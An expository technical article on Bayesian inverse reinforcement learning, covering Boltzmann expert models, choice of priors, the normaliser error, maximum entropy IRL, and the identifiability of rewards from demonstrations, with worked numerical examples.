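# Inferring Reward Functions from Demonstrations with Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Successor Features

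## What does it mean to infer a reward function from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The observed agent, called the expert, is usually a person, such as a driver joining a motorway or a pilot flying a helicopter. The learner, a computer program, receives demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and the actions the expert took in them. It then looks for a reward function, a numerical scoring of states and actions, under which the expert's choices make sense. Bayesian IRL produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. Successor features summarise what a course of action will lead to, which lets the learner test many candidate reward functions with little computation.

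### States, actions and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent occupies a state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. The agent also receives a reward r(s,a), which may be negative. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

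A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy collects a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here the subscripts count time steps. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. A Q-value is more specific: Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The starred version, Q*(s,a), assumes that the agent behaves optimally after the first action. It obeys the Bellman equation:

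Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q*(s′,a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available in each. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from wherever it leads. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q* in every state.

Ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from rewards. It works well when somebody can write the reward down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give chess as the easy case, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and cleaning a table as a hard one. Driving is also hard to specify, as Arora and Doshi (2018) show in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when they try to write a reward for a car merging into heavy traffic. They give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that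 of the neighbouring car and −1 for an action that does the opposite. This reward accounts for speed but not for the gap to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add terms and balance them by trial and error.

Most IRL methods give the reward some structure to make the search manageable. A common choice is a list of features φ(s,a), measurable properties of a state and action such as speed or distance to the next car, and a vector of reward weights w. The reward is their dot product:

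r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + …

Learning the reward then means learning the weights. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known project in which researchers learned an expert operator's preferences over 24 features and used the resulting reward to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

### The fork

A three-state decision process illustrates these quantities. An agent starts in state s₀, where action a₁ leads deterministically to s₁ and action a₂ to s₂. Both s₁ and s₂ are absorbing, so the agent never leaves once it reaches either one. The reward at each step is w₁ in s₁, w₂ in s₂ and zero in s₀, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The feature vector φ is (1,0) in s₁, (0,1) in s₂ and (0,0) in s₀, so the unknown reward is the pair w = (w₁, w₂).

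For s₁ the Bellman equation reads V(s₁) = w₁ + 0.9V(s₁), which gives V(s₁) = 10w₁. Getting there takes one step, so Q*(s₀,a₁) = 0.9 × 10w₁ = 9w₁. By the same steps Q*(s₀,a₂) = 9w₂. The two actions therefore differ in value by

Q*(s₀,a₁) − Q*(s₀,a₂) = 9(w₁ − w₂).

The multiplier is γ/(1 − γ), so it depends heavily on the agent's patience. At γ = 0.5 it would be 1, and the choice between the same two destinations would matter far less to the agent.

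### Running the problem backwards

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, gave the inverse problem its current form. The task, as quoted by Ramachandran and Amir (2007) in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is to determine "the reward function that an agent is optimizing", given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formulated this problem for MDPs. They assumed that the states, actions and transition probabilities were known but the reward was not, and asked which reward functions would make the observed policy optimal. They considered both the case where the learner knows the expert's whole policy and the more realistic case where it has only a finite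 set of recorded trajectories.

Both the idea and the mathematics had precedents. Control theorists had studied essentially the same question as "inverse optimal control" since Kalman's work in 1964, and economists had developed dynamic discrete choice models to estimate people's preferences from the decisions they make over time. Rawat and Rust show that the two literatures have closely related formulas despite their separate origins.

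Inferring a reward function can serve two purposes, which call for different measures of success. In what Ramachandran and Amir call reward learning, the reward is itself the object of interest. For example, a biologist modelling an animal wants to know what the animal values, and a poker program plays better if it can estimate how much its human opponent values money or favours certain hands. The natural measure here is the distance between the estimated reward and the true one. In apprenticeship learning, the reward is only a step towards acting well, so the natural measure is how much value the learner's policy loses under the expert's true reward.

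A learner can do badly on one of these measures and perfectly on the other. Suppose the true weights at the fork are (1, 0) and the learner estimates (5, 3). The estimate is a distance of 5 from the true weights, which is poor reward learning. It is still perfect apprenticeship learning, because a₁ is the better action under both weight vectors and the learner's policy loses no value. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that assumes the reward is linear in known features. Its policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, even though it may never recover the expert's reward. This works because two policies that accumulate the same discounted features have the same value whatever the weights are.

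### Copying the expert, and why a reward can travel further

If the aim is to act well, the learner could skip the reward and copy the expert directly. Behavioural cloning does this by training a predictor with each recorded state as the input and the expert's action as the correct label. It needs no model of the environment, no planning, and no assumption that the expert was optimising anything. For a fixed task with plentiful data, it may be enough.

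A cloned policy can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the expert always chose a₁ at the fork, and the two roads then swap ends, so that a₁ leads to s₂ and a₂ to s₁. The cloned policy still picks a₁ in s₀ and ends in the wrong state. A learner that has inferred w₁ > w₂ solves the Bellman equation again with the new transition probabilities and picks a₂. The expert's preferences haven't changed, but P has. A policy combines the two, so we can't tell from the policy alone which part of it to revise. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, note that even a small change in transition noise can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward intact. If the new environment has extra states, the learner may only have to extend the reward to cover them.

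Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2018) used demonstrations to train simulated four-legged robots, called "ants", to walk, and then disabled two of the legs. The ant trained by an imitation method, which rewarded it for being indistinguishable from the expert, failed completely. An ant trained with a learned reward designed to transfer to new conditions developed a crawling gait, which it could not have copied because no demonstration contained it.

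Economists rely on the same property to predict the effects of policies that no government has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over the years, so past behaviour alone shows almost nothing about what a lower tax would do. According to Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the market would respond to other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The largest published real-world use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips. The recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent on the team's measure of quality.

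All of this assumes that the learner has found the right reward, or one close enough for the new setting. Suppose a₁ in the fork example becomes unreliable, leading half the time to s₁ and half the time to an absorbing state with no reward. Its value falls to 4.5w₁, while the value of a₂ is still 9w₂. The agent should stay with a₁ if the weights are (1, 0.2), where the values are 4.5 and 1.8, but switch to a₂ if the weights are (1, 0.8), where they are 4.5 and 7.2. An expert who never makes mistakes would have chosen a₁ at the original fork under either set of weights, so the demonstrations fit both and don't show which action is right after the change.

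### Why one answer is not enough

An expert who always picks a₁ at the fork is optimal exactly when w₁ ≥ w₂, which holds for half of the plane of possible weights. That half includes (0, 0), which gives zero reward everywhere and so makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as the central difficulty of the problem. More data of the same kind does not necessarily resolve it. Russell had already observed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

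Ng and Russell addressed this by adding a preference among the rewards that fit. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to their paper, explains the two rules of thumb. The first favours rewards that maximise the margin by which the expert's action beats the next best, within a cap on reward size. The second penalises large rewards, which tends to leave most states with zero reward. Standard linear programming can solve the resulting problem quickly. At the fork, with weights capped between −1 and 1 and a light penalty, the rules select w = (1, −1). The demonstrations don't support the −1, because the expert's choice of a₁ is no evidence that s₂ is unpleasant rather than neutral. The weights (1, 0) fit equally well. With a heavy enough penalty, the rules select (0, 0) instead.

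Ramachandran and Amir argued that it is a mistake to search for a single reward function, and illustrated this with an MDP of four states, s₀ to s₃. The expert takes action a₁ in every state. In s₁, that action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4, to s₂ with probability 0.3 and to s₃ with probability 0.3. All other actions are deterministic. A high reward at s₁ would explain why the policy keeps returning there, but a high reward at s₂ or s₃ would also explain the policy, because taking a₁ in s₁ gives a 0.3 probability of reaching each of them.

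These three rewards describe quite different goals, and none is trivial like the all-zero reward. If someone added an action that led straight to s₂ and stayed there, an expert who valued s₂ would take it, but one who valued s₁ would not. A program that had settled on one of the three rewards would predict the expert's choice with a confidence that the demonstrations don't support. Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping all the candidates and assigning each a probability, starting from a prior distribution and updating it by Bayes' rule as the expert acts.

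### Russell's three principles

Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems pursue what people want, are particularly interested in this approach. In 2019 Russell proposed three principles for developing beneficial AI. The machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences. It should begin uncertain about what those preferences are. The ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

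*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) describes apprenticeship learning through Bayesian IRL as a way to put the principles into practice. The prior distribution over rewards represents the machine's initial uncertainty, and the demonstrations supply the human behaviour. The learner combines them to compute a posterior, an updated distribution over rewards, and uses it to choose a policy that should do well under the true reward, which it cannot see. Bajgar and colleagues note that most of the IRL that engineers have scaled up to real roads and maps skips the posterior and learns only a single estimate of the reward. They object that several rewards may fit the behaviour equally well, however much of it there is, and that any real set of demonstrations is limited. A posterior represents both kinds of uncertainty, so the learner can act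 cautiously where plausible rewards differ, or ask for another demonstration where one would help most.

The third principle does not specify how behaviour reflects preferences, so a learner must make some assumption about this before it can infer a reward function. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, rather than exploring, for instance, and that the expert's policy stays the same over time. A driver new to a city violates both assumptions by exploring and by changing routes from week to week. If the driver turns down a dead end, a learner that relies on these assumptions will treat the turn as evidence that the driver likes dead ends.

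## How do demonstrations become a probability distribution over rewards?

Ramachandran and Amir build the posterior from two ingredients: the prior, P(r), and the likelihood, P(D|r), which is the probability that an expert with reward r would produce the demonstrations D. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(r|D) = P(D|r) P(r) / P(D)

The denominator P(D) is the average of the likelihood over all rewards the prior allows. It is the same for every r, so it only scales the posterior to sum to 1.

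### A model of an imperfect expert

The likelihood depends on how the expert turns rewards into actions. If the learner assumed an expert who never errs, a single slip could rule out the true reward for good. Ramachandran and Amir assume instead that the expert is more likely to choose an action the higher its Q-value, and that this tendency is stronger the more the learner trusts the expert's ability. They model it with an exponential function. In the form that most researchers now use, an expert with reward r picks action a in state s with probability

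P(a|s,r) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s,a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in s, and Q* is the optimal Q-value under r. This function is a softmax, and an agent that follows it is called a Boltzmann expert, after the distribution of the same form in physics. The coefficient β (beta) sets how reliably the expert picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always chooses the best action. In between, it makes mistakes, but it makes those that lose a lot of reward less often than those that lose little.

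The rule has some empirical support. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which it predicted human actions well or let a program learn accurately from human demonstrations. Where the rule is doubtful, a learner can use another without changing the rest of the method. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) lists alternatives such as models of irrational behaviour and a model in which the expert acts perfectly apart from occasional lapses.

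To combine many observed actions, we multiply their probabilities, each conditioned on the reward and the state in which the expert acted. We can do this because the expert's policy does not change over time, so given the reward and the current state, each action is independent of earlier ones. Each state–action pair contributes its own factor, so the record can have gaps or consist of isolated pairs.

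People can violate this independence assumption. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, had ten people physically correct a robot arm's motion in three tasks. The learner estimated their objectives more accurately when it modeled each correction as dependent on the previous ones. Participants often seemed to be fixing mistakes in their last correction.

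A recorded trajectory also contains the environment's moves, so its full probability is

P(D|r) = P(s₀) × Π P(aₜ|sₜ,r) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

where Π denotes a product over time steps. The starting probability and the transition probabilities do not contain r. They multiply the likelihood of every candidate reward by the same amount, so they appear in both P(D|r) and P(D) and cancel. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this for any expert whose choices depend only on the current state. The learner still needs to know the transition probabilities, or have some way to estimate their effects, because Q* depends on them.

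### Two candidate rewards at the fork

Suppose the learner considers only two sets of weights at the fork, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and gives each a prior probability of one half. Let β be 0.2. Under (1, 0), action a₁ is worth 9 and a₂ is worth 0, so the expert picks a₁ with probability

e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + 1) = 0.858.

Under (0, 1) the values swap, so the probability of a₁ is 0.142. The priors are equal, so after one choice of a₁ the posterior probability of (1, 0) is 0.858 / (0.858 + 0.142), which is 0.858.

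Each choice of a₁ multiplies the odds in favour of (1, 0) by e^1.8, or about 6, and each choice of a₂ divides them by the same factor. If the expert picks a₁ in three episodes, the odds reach about 221 to 1, a probability of 0.9955. If the expert then picks a₂ once, the probability falls to 0.973, the same as after two choices of a₁. A model in which the expert always acts optimally would give these four choices zero probability under either reward, since neither reward makes both actions optimal.

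### The normaliser

In their 2007 paper, Ramachandran and Amir write the likelihood slightly differently, as exp(βQ*(s,a)) divided by a normalising constant Z, which they ignore when they analyse PolicyWalk, their algorithm for sampling from the posterior. But the sum in the softmax depends on Q-values, so it changes with the reward and does not cancel. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the 2007 likelihood an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach. They use a softmax in each state, as do Choi and Kim in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

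The two versions give the same result in the calculation above because the sum is e^1.8 + 1 under both rewards. They differ for a third candidate, (2, 2), which makes both roads equally good. The softmax then gives a₁ a probability of 0.5, so a choice of a₁ favours (1, 0). Without the sum, (2, 2) scores e^3.6 and (1, 0) only e^1.8, so the same choice favours (2, 2) by a factor of six. The simplified likelihood favours any reward that makes the chosen action valuable, even if the alternatives are just as valuable.

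Treating Z as constant also counts steps where the expert had no real choice as evidence. After taking a₁, the agent stays in s₁ whatever it does. All actions there have the same Q-value, so the softmax gives them equal probability under every reward and the posterior doesn't change. With a constant Z, however, each further recorded step in s₁ multiplies the odds for (1, 0) over (0, 1) by e², about 7.4. One choice followed by two such steps would raise the probability of (1, 0) to 0.997, higher than three genuine choices do.

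Hoegerman and Losey show how this error can reverse a robot's conclusion. A person demonstrates the angle at which a robot arm should hold a cup, and the robot considers two rewards, one for holding it horizontally and one for holding it vertically. A horizontal cup scores −5 under the first reward, which is the best score possible under that reward, and about −1.6 under the second, which is the worst possible under that one. If the person holds the cup horizontally, a robot that ignores the normaliser compares −5 with −1.6 and concludes that the person wants it vertical, and raising β makes the robot more certain of this wrong answer.

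Ignoring the normaliser is safe only if it is the same for every candidate reward. Hoegerman and Losey prove that, for linear rewards with weight vectors of length 1, the normaliser is constant only if the feature totals of the possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero, a condition few real tasks meet. They also simulated 100 people in each of three robot tasks, and ignoring the normaliser gave the least accurate rewards in all three.

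### What β can and cannot tell the learner

Multiplying every reward by a positive number k also multiplies every Q-value by k. The likelihood depends only on the product βQ*, so dividing β by k cancels the change. For example, an expert with weights (1, 0) and β = 0.2 picks a₁ exactly as often as one with weights (10, 0) and β = 0.02. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which studies the same problem with several competing agents, describes this as an ambiguity between a highly rational agent playing for low stakes and a highly irrational agent playing for high stakes.

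Suppose the expert picks a₁ in 80 of 100 episodes. The softmax reproduces this frequency when 9β(w₁ − w₂) = ln 4, so β(w₁ − w₂) is about 0.154. The frequency of mistakes therefore indicates how strong the preference is relative to the noise in the expert's choices. More episodes would make this estimate more precise but would never separate β from the weights.

The learner has to get the scale from somewhere else. Many researchers set β by hand. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis restrict the reward to values between 0 and 1, put a prior on β, and infer the two together, so the prior supplies the scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that estimating β for a human judge requires a calibration reward function, which the learner already knows.

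A wrong β makes the learner update too slowly or too quickly. With the two candidates (1, 0) and (0, 1), a single choice of a₁ by the expert gives the first candidate a probability of only 0.545 if β is 0.02, but odds of about 65 million to one if β is 2. A learner that overestimates the expert's reliability could therefore treat a single mistake as nearly conclusive evidence.

### What different priors assume

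A prior can delay the effect of the evidence. If the learner starts with a probability of 0.1 for (1, 0) and 0.9 for (0, 1), one choice of a₁ at β = 0.2 raises the first probability to only 0.40, though three choices raise it to 0.96. When two rewards predict the same behaviour, no number of demonstrations can change their relative probability, so the prior alone determines it. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (2, 1) have the same difference, so they give the same probability of a₁.

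Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend only on the state. Most of their priors draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, which avoids assuming structure that the learner has no evidence for. The simplest uses a uniform distribution between −Rmax and Rmax, which assumes nothing except the range. They also suggest giving equal weight to every real-valued reward, but with a softmax likelihood the resulting posterior may not be a probability distribution. At the fork, for example, the likelihood does not fall as w₁ and w₂ rise together, so the posterior has an infinite total.

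For problems where most states have negligible rewards, Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian prior, proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²) for a reward of r, or a Laplacian prior, proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ). Both peak at zero, and σ sets the typical size of a reward. At the fork, the Laplacian gives (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) the same density, because the absolute values add up to 1 for each. The Gaussian gives (0.5, 0.5) a higher density, because squaring penalises one large reward more than two small ones with the same total. A Laplacian prior therefore suits a task in which a few states have nearly all the reward.

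"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range for planning tasks, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. The paper's formula is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones. A skewed Beta distribution would be a better fit because goal states are rare.

The Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, drops the assumption that the rewards of different states are independent. Ramachandran and Amir use it for adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has the key or whether a door is locked. States that differ in only one fact are neighbours and often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door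 is locked. The prior has a term for each pair of neighbours that can make similar rewards more probable, and another term that shifts all rewards up or down. In games they generated from a database of common-sense knowledge, the Ising prior recovered the rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

### The most probable reward

A learner that needs a single reward function can choose the one with the highest posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule turns the product into a sum, so the MAP estimate maximises ln P(D|r) + ln P(r). The first term measures how well the reward fits the behaviour, and the second measures how plausible the reward was beforehand. Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior if the expert is optimal and the learner knows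 the whole policy.

The logarithm of the Laplacian prior is a constant minus the sum of the absolute rewards divided by 2σ, which is the same penalty that Ng and Russell use to push most rewards to zero. The match between the other terms is less obvious, and the 2007 paper doesn't prove it. Ng and Russell maximise the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best action, whereas the 2007 likelihood contains only the value of the action taken. Choi and Kim later extended the idea to several other IRL algorithms by giving each one its own likelihood.

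The MAP estimate can be a poor summary because it depends on the posterior's height but not its width. For example, a posterior could have a narrow spike of height 10 and width 0.01, and a plateau of height 1 and width 0.9 elsewhere. The MAP estimate would lie on the spike, which holds only a tenth of the probability. Ramachandran and Amir expect posteriors in IRL to have several peaks, as in their four-state example where three different goals explain the same policy. They prefer the posterior mean, and prove that planning with it minimises expected loss.

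Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean averages in many rewards that are inconsistent with the demonstrated behaviour. They illustrate this with a chain of five states, where action a₁ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and a₂ always returns to the left end. The rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero between, and the optimal policy is to take a₁ everywhere. The learner sees the optimal action in every state and has to infer the two end rewards. Even with a Gaussian prior centred on the true values, planning with the posterior mean gives the wrong action at the left end. Planning with the MAP estimate gives the optimal action in every state.

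Their grid-world tests are less one-sided. With a uniform prior, the policy from the MAP estimate lost less value than the policy from the mean in three of the four settings where both methods ran, though the mean was closer to the true weights in all four. With a Gaussian prior that matched the true distribution of weights, the MAP policy lost less value in all four. Part of that gap may come from the sampling algorithm, which only approximates the mean.

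### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, drawing each state's reward from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two kinds of imperfect expert. One learned by trial and error with the Q-learning algorithm, and they kept it from fully converging on the optimal policy. The other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, slightly fewer than the task required. The learner saw the experts' trajectories and used PolicyWalk with a uniform prior.

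For both experts, the Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value. Neither expert followed the Boltzmann formula and the prior did not match the Gaussian that generated the rewards, so the method tolerated some error in both the likelihood and the prior. In a problem with 16 states, the researchers also found that the set of samples from the posterior was very similar to the set of generated rewards that had led the expert to the same trajectory.

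These results come from artificial problems and a comparison with only one other algorithm, and a later comparison was less favourable. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the 2007 approach, their own samplers and two other methods on random decision problems and mazes, averaging over 100 runs with a Boltzmann agent as the expert. Their main sampler, which infers β along with the reward, consistently produced better policies than the expert's, because the learner could infer the expert's reward and then pursue it with fewer mistakes. The 2007 approach did not improve on the expert on average. It depended heavily on its starting point and improved only slightly on the reward that Ng and Russell's algorithm supplied to it. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis attribute this to its restrictive prior. Their test favoured their model, since the simulated expert behaved exactly as that model assumes.

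### Probabilities for whole paths

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(w·f), where f is the sum of the features along the path. Of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's average features, this one has the greatest entropy, so it adds no further preference between paths.

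The two likelihoods can lead to different inferred rewards from the same behaviour. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. At A, a driver can take route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann expert first chooses between two roads of equal value, so route 3 has a probability of one half and the others one quarter each. If drivers used the three routes equally often, a learner with the Boltzmann model would wrongly infer that routes 1 and 2 were better than route 3.

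Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the rest from their start and end points. The path model's predictions overlapped with 78.8 per cent of the distance driven, against 77.3 per cent for the Boltzmann model. The difference is statistically significant but small. Predicting the fastest route reached 72.4 per cent.

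Where actions have uncertain outcomes, the 2008 path formula is only an approximation. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains a later version that handles this case. It again uses a softmax in each state, but replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the next actions. This raises the value of a state that offers several good continuations. In the route example, the road that splits gains ln 2 in value, so drivers take it two thirds of the time and each route again gets one third. The Boltzmann expert's Q*, by contrast, is calculated as if every choice after the current action will be perfect, even though the model predicts that the expert will keep making mistakes.

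## What can demonstrations not settle?

The weights (1, 0) and (2, 1) predict the same choices at the fork, so no number of episodes can distinguish them. This kind of ambiguity remains even with unlimited demonstrations from an expert who fits the learner's model perfectly. If the model of the expert is wrong, the learner also misinterprets the demonstrations, and more of them can make it more confident in a mistake.

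### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number. (This capital phi is unrelated to the features φ.) Now change the reward to

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a bonus for entering a state with a high Φ and pays it back on the next step. Along a trajectory the added terms are

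−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

where the subscripts count time steps. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The return from a state s therefore falls by Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, and so does every Q-value in that state:

Q*′(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s)

The factor exp(−βΦ(s)) multiplies the softmax's numerator and every term in its denominator, so it cancels. Both rewards therefore give any set of demonstrations the same likelihood, and only the prior can make one more probable than the other. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this change to the reward, called potential shaping, in 1999 and proved that it never alters which policies are optimal.

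Suppose the weights at the fork are (1, 0) and Φ is 10 in s₁ and zero elsewhere. Moving from s₀ to s₁ now earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, and each later step in s₁ earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. The new expert is therefore rewarded only for arriving in s₁, whereas the original expert earns 1 for each step there. Both value a₁ at 9 and a₂ at 0, so with β = 0.2 both pick a₁ with probability 0.858.

The fork's features rule out the second expert by assumption, since they cannot represent a reward for arriving. The only potentials that fit those features are equal in s₁ and s₂ and 0.9 times as large in s₀. These potentials add the same number to w₁ and w₂, so demonstrations still cannot distinguish (1, 0) from (2, 1).

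Adding a constant c to every reward is also potential shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state. This holds only if the task never ends. In a maze where the reward is −1 per step until the agent finds the exit, adding 2 to the reward for every step would make it optimal to stay inside.

Cao and colleagues count how much freedom remains. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the expert's policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 free, one for each state. They prove that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any choice of state values v, exactly one reward produces both:

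r(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that demonstrations leave the same ambiguity about the reward whether the expert uses Q* or the "soft" values of maximum causal entropy IRL. If the reward may depend on the next state, this ambiguity comes from potential shaping and from the fact that only an action's expected reward affects behaviour. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 for the two outcomes produce the same behaviour as rewards of 1 and 1.

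Demonstrations also provide no information about rewards in states the expert could never have reached. The posterior for those rewards equals the prior, unless the prior links them to rewards elsewhere. If the environment later changes in a way that makes such a state reachable, the learner will plan using its prior.

Demonstrations from an expert who never errs leave even more of the reward function undetermined, because only the frequency of mistakes shows how strong a preference is. Any estimate of that strength depends entirely on the assumed pattern of mistakes.

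### When the ambiguity matters

Potential shaping does no harm if the learner will act in the same environment where it watched the expert. Shaping changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Skalse and colleagues generalise this into a test, under which ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. For most kinds of data, the ambiguity is harmless when computing an optimal policy in an unchanged environment, but not when finding out what an animal values.

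Changed dynamics are harder. Suppose the learner at the fork stores its reward by state and action, and has inferred a reward of 9 for taking a₁ in s₀ and zero for everything else. This reward fits the demonstrations as well as the true weights (1, 0) do. If the two roads then swap destinations, the learner still takes a₁, ends in s₂ and loses 9 units of return, as does a cloned policy.

The learner would have avoided this error if it had attached the 9 to the move from s₀ to s₁, because potential shaping terms cancel under any transition probabilities. But action a₁ never led from s₀ to s₂ in the demonstrations, so they don't constrain the reward for that move, which is the one that matters after the swap. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a learned reward can give an action any expected reward and still fit the original behaviour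 perfectly. The result relies on letting the reward depend on the next state.

The usual argument for learning a reward instead of copying a policy is that rewards transfer to new environments. These examples show that the transfer depends on assumptions about the reward's structure as well as on the demonstrations. At the fork, it comes from assuming that the reward depends only on the agent's current state.

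### What several experts can reveal

A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor, such as γ = 0.5, can help. If the true reward is 1 for each step in s₁, action a₁ is worth only 1 to this expert, who picks it 55 per cent of the time with β = 0.2. If the true reward is instead 9, given once for taking a₁, the expert picks it 86 per cent of the time. Comparing the two experts therefore separates two rewards that the patient expert's behaviour alone could not.

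Cao and colleagues prove that the behavior of two experts who share a reward identifies it up to a constant if their discount factors or environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of reward shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same wrong reward.

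*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two experts in different environments identify the reward up to a constant. For each action, the test places the matrix I − γ₁P₁ beside I − γ₂P₂, then stacks the results for all actions. Here I is the identity matrix, γ₁ and γ₂ are the experts' discount factors, and P₁ and P₂ hold the action's transition probabilities in the two environments. With n states, the experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. This condition held in all 100 random problems that the researchers generated, and in a 100-state grid where the experts faced different amounts of random movement.

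The fork fails the test even with two discount factors. The experts reveal how s₁ compares with s₂, but not how either compares with s₀, because the agent leaves s₀ after one step whatever action it takes.

In some environments, demonstrations cannot identify the reward, however many experts provide them. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, such as the weather or the stock market, which changes independently of the agent and of everything else in the state. An expert may enjoy sunny days, but no action brings more of them, so this preference never shows in behaviour. It also doesn't affect what the learner should do. In a 400-state grid with wind, demonstrations from four experts who had faced different winds were not enough to identify the reward, but the recovered reward still produced an optimal policy under a wind absent from the demonstrations.

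Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features can remove the remaining ambiguity. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the behavior of two experts left the reward ambiguous because productivity varied exogenously. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same behavior was enough to determine all three weights exactly. This result assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

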